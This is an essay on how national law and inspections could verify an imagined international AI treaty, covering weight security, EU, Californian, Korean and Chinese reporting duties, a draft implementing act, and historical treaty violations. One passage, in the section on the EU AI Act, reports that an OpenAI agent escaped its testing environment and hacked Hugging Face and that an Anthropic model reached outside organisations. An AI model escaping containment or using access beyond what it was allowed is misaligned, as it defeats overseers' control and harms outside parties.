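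Model weights need stronger protection than a chemical recipe. The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might increase the risk of industrial espionage only slightly, since spies had many other methods and companies could prepare. A chemist who glimpses a reactor still has to work out how to run the process, but copying the weights gives a thief the finished model. Inspectors should therefore never connect their own equipment to a computer that holds the weights.

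Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides have physically secured. Such a cluster could repeat part of the declared training and report only whether the result matched, so nobody would have to hand over the weights, code or data. But much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to cheat, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around it until research advances. Inspectors could interview engineers much sooner, though that works only if the engineers cannot lie convincingly.

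Congress would have to adapt the chemical inspection rules for an AI statute. Those rules exclude research data unless the chemical weapons treaty requires its disclosure. A developer could describe nearly all its training code and logs as research, so the AI treaty would have to name the records that inspectors may see. The chemical rules also let the owner, operator or occupant of a site consent to a visit. If Developer A rents chips in another company's building, the landlord might let inspectors in while the developer withholds the logs, so the statute should bind both.

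The rule barring other agencies from the visit would be worth copying. Developer A may worry less about the treaty than about the several million books it used without permission. If publishers could obtain the inspectors' notes for a lawsuit, the developer would have a strong reason to resist inspection. Congress could forbid that use of the notes and leave publishers free to gather their own evidence. Publishers would object for the same reason that others objected to sheltering polluters.

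Inspections would also raise again the constitutional question of whether a warrant is needed. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards as industries regulated closely enough to allow inspections without a warrant. It declined to add hotels, so it is uncertain whether AI developers would qualify. Administrative warrants are safer, with visits on a fixed calendar to show neutrality, since a random draw is weak evidence of neutrality among a handful of companies. Tanzman's plan for regular domestic inspections also becomes feasible. Quarterly visits to 50 data centres would come to 200 a year, as many as the OPCW made to industry worldwide in 2024.

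### When the developer works for the military

Some secrets at a developer's site belong to the government. If Developer A adapts its models for the armed forces, its computers may hold military plans or information about what intelligence agencies can do. The company could not lawfully show these to foreign inspectors. American chemical plants face a milder version of this problem. They must tell BIS about any technology under arms export controls before inspectors see it.

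Developer A could keep its military work in a separate hall. Inspectors would count the chips there, or measure the electricity going in, without seeing what the chips were running. This would protect military secrets, but the company could also hide a commercial training run there by calling it defence work.

Limiting the size of the hall would reduce that risk. A secret training run of 10^26 operations would take about 19 months in a hall with 5,000 H100 chips, compared with about a month on 100,000. The military could still use the hall to run and adjust existing models. Newer chips would shorten the training time, so the parties should set the limit in operations per second instead of counting chips.

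## What AI laws already compel and what a treaty would need

Several AI laws already require developers to report to an authority, and some punish false answers. No government wrote its AI laws to carry out a treaty, but these requirements supply part of what a treaty would need from its member states. The laws have different gaps, which is a drawback because a treaty works best if every party can get much the same facts from its own developers.

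The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It binds companies directly, as Euratom's nuclear rules do, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. California has a safety law, SB 53, and a separate law on training data, AB 2013. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), it is modelled largely on SB 53, which has also inspired a framework in Illinois. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, and China has required filings from public generative AI services since 2023.

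| Law | Whom it covers | Who receives the reports | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | State Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
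| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California AB 2013 | Anyone who offers generative AI to Californians | The public, through the developer's website | None stated in the law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Among others, systems trained with at least 10^26 operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
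| China's filing rules | Public services that can shape opinion | Cyberspace Administration | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for a false filing |

### What Developer A would have to report today

Suppose Developer A is based in California and has finished a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 applies to it because the run exceeds the law's threshold, which is the same as the imagined treaty's. The company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also publish a report before it releases a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from models used only internally.

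None of these documents has to give the date of the run, the computing power or the sources of the data. The number of operations determines whether SB 53 covers a developer, but the developer never has to file it. Officials must work out for themselves which developers exceed the threshold, and Ziosi lists which companies to cover among the questions California still has to settle.

EU law requires much more of the information the treaty would need. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, 10^25 operations. It must also keep technical documentation on the computing power, training time and data, and give it to the AI Office on request. For Developer A, that documentation would contain nearly everything in the treaty's declaration.

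But the Act concerns models placed on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. If Developer A used its new model only to write its own software, it could argue that it had no obligations under the Act. The limits of this exemption are already in dispute. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that breaks out of a test.

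China's rules have a similar gap because they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company that does offer generative AI to the public there must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. When officials inspect it, the company must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its staff labelled the data. South Korea requires developers above its threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the ministry, but this is also a safety report rather than a record of training runs.

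A treaty could therefore not work just by collecting the information governments already receive, because each government may receive something different. EU regulators might know the size of Developer A's training run, California regulators might know the developer's opinion of the risks, and the Chinese government might know nothing about either.

### What a summary of training data leaves out

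Training data is the only subject on which several laws already require something close to the treaty's third item. Since August 2025, the EU has required providers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers name the large public datasets they used, say whether they licensed private ones, and state whether they trained on users' data or on text that other models produced. They also describe their web crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains, ranked by how much content they copied from each.

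A newspaper can use the summary to see whether its website was a major source, and a regulator can use it to see whether a developer relied on private conversations. But the summary does not list individual works, and it gives quantities only in broad ranges. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

Those ranges are too wide to reveal whether Developer A left out the books. Five million books of 100,000 tokens each come to 500 billion tokens, which would be 2.5 per cent of a 20-trillion-token training set. Leaving them out reduces the total to 19.5 trillion, which falls in the same range. If Developer A reported honestly, the summary would probably name the site from which it took the books, since 500 billion tokens would put that site high on the list of domains.

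Outsiders can partly check a training-data summary by prompting the model to recite a particular book. A model that recites the book was trained on its text, though the text may have come from another website that quoted it. Failure to recite proves little, because models do not memorize most of their training text and developers train them not to recite it.

Missing summaries are much easier to catch than false ones. Some of the Commission's first letters to providers went to companies that had published no summary, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

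California's AB 2013 imposes a similar requirement. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their datasets that includes the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law states no penalty, so prosecutors would probably have to use California's general law on unfair competition, which allows $2,500 per violation.

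In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. It argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, so forcing the company to disclose it would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and was too vague to follow. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeded, partly because xAI had described its secrets so generally that the court could not tell what a high-level summary would reveal.

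The ruling was preliminary. A treaty's demands would be easier to defend in one respect, because Developer A would file with a national authority that keeps the answers confidential, whereas AB 2013 requires developers to publish theirs, where xAI's competitors can read them. But they would be harder to defend in another, because a useful declaration has to be more specific than AB 2013's summary, and a developer could more easily point to a real secret in it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep trade secrets and then discloses them, but not if the company knew the disclosure terms when it submitted them. An implementing act should therefore specify from the start what information will be sent abroad.

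### What a false answer costs

The EU has the only penalty in the table large enough to matter to a company the size of Developer A. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A fine of three per cent of Developer A's turnover is enough to make lying unprofitable even if the chance of detection is modest. Negligence is a lower bar than the British chemical law sets, and it would cover a manager who deliberately avoided asking how many operations the run had used.

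The European Commission's *Article 91* also rules out some excuses. Each request must state its legal basis, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a wrong answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements, but only about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, and, for large developers, whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. If Developer A told the state that its run had used 9 × 10^25 operations, the attorney general would first have to argue that this was a statement about catastrophic risk. A lie about several million books would almost certainly fall outside the ban. Even where the ban applies, the $1 million penalty cap is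 too low to deter Developer A.

South Korea can fine companies for failures such as not telling users they are dealing with AI, not appointing a Korean representative, or disobeying an order to correct a violation. A false risk report is therefore punishable only if the company refuses a ministry order to correct it. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

China's fine for a false filing is the smallest in the table, but the authorities can also cancel a filing that a company obtained by concealing facts or submitting false material. Without a filing, the company cannot lawfully offer the service to the public. For a developer with many millions of Chinese users, losing the filing would cost far more than 100,000 yuan.

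The main thing these AI laws lack is prison terms for managers, which chemical and nuclear statutes include. The AI laws rely instead on financial penalties for companies. The EU could not easily add prison terms to the AI Act, because criminal law is mostly the responsibility of its member states.

### How far officials can look inside

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct problems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as an escalating sequence that starts with requests for information. An amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), simplified other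 parts of the Act but did not delay these powers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, drawing on experience of representing providers). More than 30 companies received questions on safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, relaying Euronews). By late November the Commission had gone back to both companies to ask how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act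 Newsletter #115*).

The European Commission, unlike the OPCW, can question a company in San Francisco without asking the US government, because the company sells its models in Europe. A party to an AI treaty could do the same if its market were large enough, but it would lose that leverage over any developer willing to stay out of its market.

If documents do not settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, allows it to request the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation if they are independent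 of the company, and the Commission reviews their contracts with the company over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

On paper, this access goes further than any chemical inspector's. Two things limit it as a template for a treaty. First, it belongs to the Commission and experts it appoints, whom American developers may distrust but need not regard as agents of a rival power. A Chinese inspector would not be allowed access to the weights. Second, the rules apply to the model, and no provision on general-purpose models authorises officials to enter a data centre, count the chips and compare them with the logs.

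South Korea's law lets ministry officials enter a company's premises and examine books, documents and other material if the ministry suspects a violation. California's SB 53 gives officials no such power, although the attorney general can demand evidence in an investigation. The state also passed a law on standards for AI audits in September 2026.

Even the European system still depends mostly on what companies choose to report. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

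### What can go abroad, and what stays secret

Information collected by a national authority is of little use to a treaty if the law forbids the authority to share it. The EU is the best prepared here too. The AI Act requires officials to protect business secrets, but it lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A treaty could serve as that agreement, although the Act would need a small amendment to cover a treaty body, which is not a country's regulator.

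SB 53 lets Californian officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. It does not mention foreign governments. The US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, so California's reports would have to go through the federal government anyway. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, so a treaty would have to count as that approval.

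*Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for preparing governments for advanced AI, recommends that governments gain information-gathering powers now and calls for secure channels through which they can share what they learn about models' capabilities and risks. Building those channels before a treaty exists would show which confidentiality rules hinder this sharing.

All of these laws make exceptions for national security. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states and does not apply to AI systems that exclusively serve military, defence or security purposes. South Korea exempts systems that serve only national defence or security. AB 2013 exempts models that a developer builds for national security and offers only to the federal government. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents on security grounds, though they must keep the full version for five years. These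 exceptions do little to weaken consumer protection, but they would be a serious gap for an arms control treaty, which exists largely to check the activities they exclude.

### The missing federal law

No US federal statute requires AI developers to report their training runs or overrides state AI laws. Congress has tried more than once to override those laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Developers have kept pressing for a federal moratorium on state enforcement, according to Zephyr Teachout's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (Capitol Forum, 2026). *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect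 their citizens unless Congress acts.

The federal government briefly had a rule close to the imagined treaty's. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the safety tests they had run on the resulting models, and who held the weights. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100 chips, had to report those too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and seek up to a year in prison for anyone who wilfully refuses.

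Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. No treaty partner could rely on a duty that a president can revoke alone. Still, the order shows that the American government could write such a duty quickly and that developers could comply with it.

The US government has other ways to influence developers. In June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the government caused two leading American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days that month. A government that can stop a model can presumably also get information about it, but this kind of pressure leaves no regular record that another state could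 examine.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a single page that calls for "robust internal controls" and partnerships with outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it names no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. It does not require companies to report anything to an authority, gives officials no right to visit, and sets no penalty for false statements. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive advertising, but that would protect customers, not treaty partners. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, a change that would make the accord usable for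 a treaty.

Several proposals would go further. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At that maximum, a false declaration left standing for a year would cost Developer A about $91 million if each day counted separately, close to the $100 million it hoped to gain. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) discusses it alongside a White House order and an OpenAI blueprint, all three from early June. A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would place independent examiners inside developers, much as federal examiners work inside large banks. None of these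 proposals was law by early December, when Just Security's *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (2026) was still discussing what Congress should do.

A federal law would be more useful for a treaty than any number of state laws, because the federal government makes the promise to other countries and so needs the power to collect the declaration. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting duties, American officials would know less about developers than they do now.

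### What existing and proposed treaties ask of national law

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, gives its parties wide discretion over how they apply it to companies. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change that choice later.

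This compromise let states with very different legal systems sign, including the United States. But a state must ratify the convention before it is bound to carry it out, and the United States has not done so. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force. It also exempts national defence, lets parties leave out activities that protect national security, and largely excludes research on systems that are not yet in use.

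The approach is tolerable in a human rights treaty, where a lax country mostly harms people within its own borders, but it would defeat the imagined treaty. If Developer A's government could choose "other appropriate measures", it might just ask the company to publish a code of conduct, and a rival government that had passed a real reporting law would be the only one disclosing anything.

Proposals for stricter AI treaties give much more detail on chips and training runs than on the laws that would control them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website to accompany a 2025 book that argues for halting work on superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the imagined treaty. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before the runs began, submit all the training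 code and give inspectors supervised access to the data.

The lower threshold would greatly change a national authority's job. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so universities and small firms would have to report. A handful of officials could supervise a few giant developers, but handling reports from all these organizations would take an agency more like a tax office.

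The draft's explicit instruction to legislate concerns banned research. Each state must create or empower a domestic agency that deters such research with penalties, and must "enact or amend legal statutes as necessary" to impose them. The articles on training runs and chips have no matching instruction. They require states to prohibit, report and register, but leave each state to work out how to get training code from a company and what happens if the company lies. Adding a clause like the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article VII would be a simple fix.

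Several of the draft's deadlines would also collide with national law:

| The draft requires | Difficulty at home |
|---|---|
| A register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days | The United States needed 18 months to pass its chemical statute and 14 more to write the rules |
| Access to a suspected site within 24 hours | American officials would need a criminal warrant if the owner refused |
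| New thresholds that the treaty body's director can impose at once, for 30 days | A company could be breaking a limit that changed the same morning |
| No contract may stop an employee from reporting a violation | A court needs a statute before it can disregard a confidentiality agreement |

The third of these is the most awkward, because few legal systems let a court punish someone for breaking a rule they could not have known. A workable version would let the national authority issue an immediate order to pause a named run, and would make disobeying that order the offence. The draft states that it was not written by experts in international law and that its numbers are guesses, so such faults are not a reason to dismiss it.

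In a related proposal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site for training runs above a monitored threshold. No chemical or nuclear inspector has a veto over a private company's lawful business, and American courts would probably ask whether Congress can grant one to a Chinese official. An implementing act could avoid the question by having an American official license each run and refuse a license whenever an inspector objected.

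*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would rely on national AI safety institutes, which would audit large projects and could pause them. Governments founded most of these institutes to test models with the developers' cooperation, so parliaments would first have to give them legal powers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would instead have countries begin with their own rules, such as prior approval of large runs and reports on how data centres are used, which an international agency would later harmonise and monitor. That order would avoid a delay like the American one over chemicals, but countries that moved first would burden their own developers without any assurance that others would follow.

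Technical proposals for verification also depend on national law. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing by a developer's staff among the ways to verify an agreement, but an engineer is unlikely to blow the whistle if their own country can prosecute them for revealing trade secrets.

### An implementing act for the imagined treaty

A statute would need about a dozen clauses to reliably deliver the declarations in the imagined treaty. Most of these clauses have at least a partial counterpart in an existing AI law, but no country has them all.

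| Clause | What it provides | Closest counterpart in AI law | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | A minister must adopt changes to the treaty's figure within 60 days | The Commission can amend the EU's figure of 10^25 | Close |
| 2. Declaration | Developers announce large runs in advance and file the details within two weeks of finishing | EU notification and technical documentation | Partial |
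| 3. Data centres | Operators report customers that use more than 10^25 operations in a month | None | None |
| 4. Records | Developers keep logs of each run for five years | California's rule on keeping unredacted safety documents | Partial |
| 5. Questions | The national authority may demand any information that the treaty requires, from anyone | EU information requests, to providers only | Partial |
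| 6. False answers | Fines for negligence; prison for knowing or reckless lies | EU fines | Partial |
| 7. Domestic inspection | Officials may enter offices and data centres | South Korea's power of entry | Close |
| 8. Foreign inspectors | Sites must admit inspectors whom the treaty body sends | None | None |
| 9. Transfer abroad | The national authority may send declarations to the treaty body | EU exchanges with foreign regulators | Partial |
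| 10. Secrecy | Officials and inspectors may use the information only for the treaty | EU rules on business secrets | Close |
| 11. Staff | Employees may report violations to the treaty body | Californian and EU whistleblower protection, for reports to domestic authorities | Partial |
| 12. Security work | Military projects must declare their computing capacity | None; most current laws exempt them | None |

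Clause 2 has to cover every run in the country, whether or not the developer sells the resulting model. This is the main correction to the EU's approach, which misses models that a company keeps for itself. The clause should also cover runs that a domestic company conducts on chips abroad, so that Developer A cannot avoid it by renting a data centre in a neighbouring country. Two governments may then receive declarations of the same run, which inconveniences the company but lets the treaty body compare them.

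Clause 3 is the most useful of the new duties because it gives the national authority a second account of the same run, from a company with a different interest. A customer that uses 10,000 H100s for a month performs about 10^25 operations, so the clause would reveal Developer A's run even if it were split among several data-centre owners. It would not work for a developer that owns its data centres, as many of the largest do. For those developers, the authority would need electricity records or the chip seller's invoices, which clause 5 would let it demand.

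The fines in clause 6 could copy the EU's, with a different maximum for start-ups that have little turnover, but the prison term has to come from elsewhere. In the United States, the existing offence of lying to the federal government would be enough once clause 2 required developers to file with a federal office. In Europe, each member state would have to create its own offence, so the EU could not enact this clause for all its members by itself.

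Clause 8 has no precedent in AI law, but drafters could take most of the wording from the American chemical statute's rules on consent and administrative warrants. They should leave out the president's power to refuse any inspection and add a list of the records that inspectors may see.

The First Amendment would limit the American version less than it would limit a law classifying AI research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that such a law would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts almost never allow. They think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The sketched act compels developers to report facts, as tax and securities laws do, and leaves them free to research and publish. xAI failed to get AB 2013 suspended in court, which suggests that courts may accept compelled reporting,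 at least when the demand is modest.

Governments would fight hardest over clause 12. Defence ministries are used to the exemptions in current law and would want to keep them, but those exemptions would let a developer escape the treaty by signing a military contract. The clause therefore requires ministries to declare the capacity of each classified hall, so that inspectors can check its size without learning what it runs.

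## Would a government use these powers honestly against its own developers

The twelve clauses would give a national authority the powers it needs, but officials would still have to use them. Suppose Developer A's electricity bills lead the authority's staff to suspect that the company understated the size of a training run to stay below the treaty's threshold. They could question the engineers, search the offices and send the treaty body a corrected government declaration. Or they could accept the company's figure and turn to other work.

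Enforcing the law immediately harms the government's own interests. Rival states learn from a corrected declaration how far Developer A has got, and the country may lose its lead if the government suspends a licence. Lower profits mean less tax, and the armed forces may be waiting for the model. If officials ignore the violation, the country avoids these losses for as long as nobody abroad finds out. If somebody does, the other parties may stop declaring their own runs, and the country loses the check on its rivals that it signed the treaty to get.

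A small model shows what the decision depends on. Suppose the treaty is worth V to the government each year, and shielding Developer A is worth a further G. Each year there is a chance q that the other parties find out, after which the treaty collapses and the government loses both. If the government values next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's, honesty pays as long as

G < V × q × d ÷ (1 − d).

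The table shows how large G can get before cheating pays better:

| Yearly chance of discovery | Patient government (d = 0.95) | Government in a hurry (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 × V | 0.5 × V |
| 10% | 1.9 × V | 0.1 × V |
| 1% | 0.19 × V | 0.01 × V |

A government might believe the race for advanced AI will end within a few years and so care little whether the treaty survives after that. Even a 50 per cent chance of discovery would deter it only if cheating was worth less than half as much as the treaty. That belief also makes a lead look more valuable, which raises G.

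A country may have only three or four leading AI developers, and some of them supply the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Officials who penalised one of these companies could delay their own military's orders. Chemical companies seldom put a government in this position, because dozens of plants file chemical returns and few ministers would notice if one had to stop work for a month.

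The armed forces could also do without chemical weapons, because they had other ways to destroy a target. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. It considers national standards a promising way to govern how companies use AI, but less promising when countries compete to have the loosest rules.

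### Two explanations of why states break treaties

Scholars disagree about how often governments cheat on purpose. Chayes and Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had served in government, argued in *On Compliance* that governments rarely do, because states negotiate treaties that suit them and officials follow the rules by routine. Weighing the costs and benefits each time would take too much effort, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who assume that the government will comply. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody could prove this tendency statistically, and offered it as a useful assumption.

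When states fall short, they wrote, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, and the time that social and economic changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty targets private conduct. To cut sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, a state needs laws, detailed regulations, scientific expertise and money to enforce limits on power stations and drivers. If this explanation is right, the remedy for a weak AI authority is more staff, more training and clearer rules.

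Ambiguity can also help a government that wants to stay just within the rules. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a missile defence system that a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against its own classified rules, and usually approved it because of design limits that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes thought the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but no Soviet lawyer had seen those rules. An AI authority could similarly adopt secret guidance under which the later stages of training count as a separate run.

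Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that good compliance records may only show that treaties require little. They compared states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes despite losing most of its rehearsal time, perhaps because it switched to easier music. Similarly, states tend to sign treaties they can keep without much effort. An AI treaty that required developers to publish safety policies they had already published would also have an excellent compliance record.

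They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each country punishes cheating with two rounds of higher tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, including a patient government with a discount factor of 0.95.

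Each explanation can be right about different treaties. A poor country may fail to file chemical forms because it has no trained staff, while a rich one may break an arms treaty because it wants the weapons. The imagined AI treaty requires only declarations, which makes it look shallow, but a declaration that reveals a national lead could harm the country that makes it, and any later limit on training would harm it more.

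### South Korea's undeclared enrichment

South Korea at first looks like a case in which the government did not know what its scientists were doing. In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state body, used lasers to enrich uranium without telling the IAEA or, apparently, their own ministry. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that they produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. That was far too little for a weapon. The government said only the institute's president had authorised the work. The institute told the ministry in late June 2004 and seems to have thought it could hide such a small quantity, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*.

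The secret lasted more than four years even though about 14 scientists took part. An honest national authority can therefore be unaware of what happens inside a state institute, let alone a private company.

But the government was less open than this account suggests. The IAEA asked to make voluntary visits to the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and inspectors entered the centre the next month, but the government did not let them take samples. It continued to say that the laser programme used no nuclear material. It disclosed the experiments on 23 August, along with its first declaration under the protocol.

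An older experiment, in which scientists separated a small amount of plutonium in Seoul in 1982, took even longer to come out. IAEA samples from the site in 1997 contained two suspicious particles. The IAEA raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any such work until March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the finding. The government said this experiment, too, had taken place without its knowledge.

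Ignorance may explain why South Korea failed to report the experiments at the time, but it does not fully explain the refusals and denials. The government came forward once inspectors had evidence and a legal right of access. It also had fairly little to lose by confessing, since the work had ended and involved tiny quantities. In November 2004 the IAEA's board shared its director general's concern (IAEA 2004) but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. A government that had to admit to a large and commercially valuable training run would have more to lose.

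### Biopreparat and other state programmes

The Soviet Union had the capacity to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention but chose to violate it. When it ratified the convention in 1975, it had already set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian enterprise that made some vaccines and medicines. This work provided plausible cover for a weapons programme because pharmaceutical companies also need fermenters and microbiologists. Biopreparat's institutes developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and the enterprise grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

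Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied doing any weapons work. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after ratification. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet government faced much weaker checks than a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

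Better national legislation would not have helped, because the officials who should have enforced the ban served the same leadership that ordered the weapons. A state that wanted to hide a military AI project would also need less disguise than Biopreparat did. A real developer already has 100,000 chips, thousands of engineers and paying customers, so the state could hide a secret project within the developer's ordinary work.

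A single country can also fail in both ways. The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) accused Burma, now Myanmar, of not declaring three fertiliser plants and a methanol plant to the OPCW. The plants belonged to the energy ministry and probably exceeded the reporting threshold. Their omission could be a clerical failure. The report also found that Burma had never declared a 1980s mustard gas programme or its site, which resembles Syria's false declaration.

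The OPCW held a workshop for Burma's officials in 2013, and American diplomats raised the old weapons site with the country's military chief in 2015. In 2020 they showed Burmese officials photographs of the laboratory. The civilian government took part in the talks, but the military never admitted the programme, and a coup in 2021 halted the discussions. This account comes from the United States, which made the accusation. It suggests that training can help an energy ministry complete its forms without getting the army to admit to a weapons programme. Under an AI treaty, too, the national authority might be honest while the defence ministry was not.

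### Prosecuting exporters for bribery

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, is a closer test because it requires governments to prosecute their own companies for bribing foreign officials. If a company wins a contract with a bribe, its home country gets the jobs and tax revenue while most of the harm falls abroad. The convention therefore bars prosecutors from considering the national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the accused.

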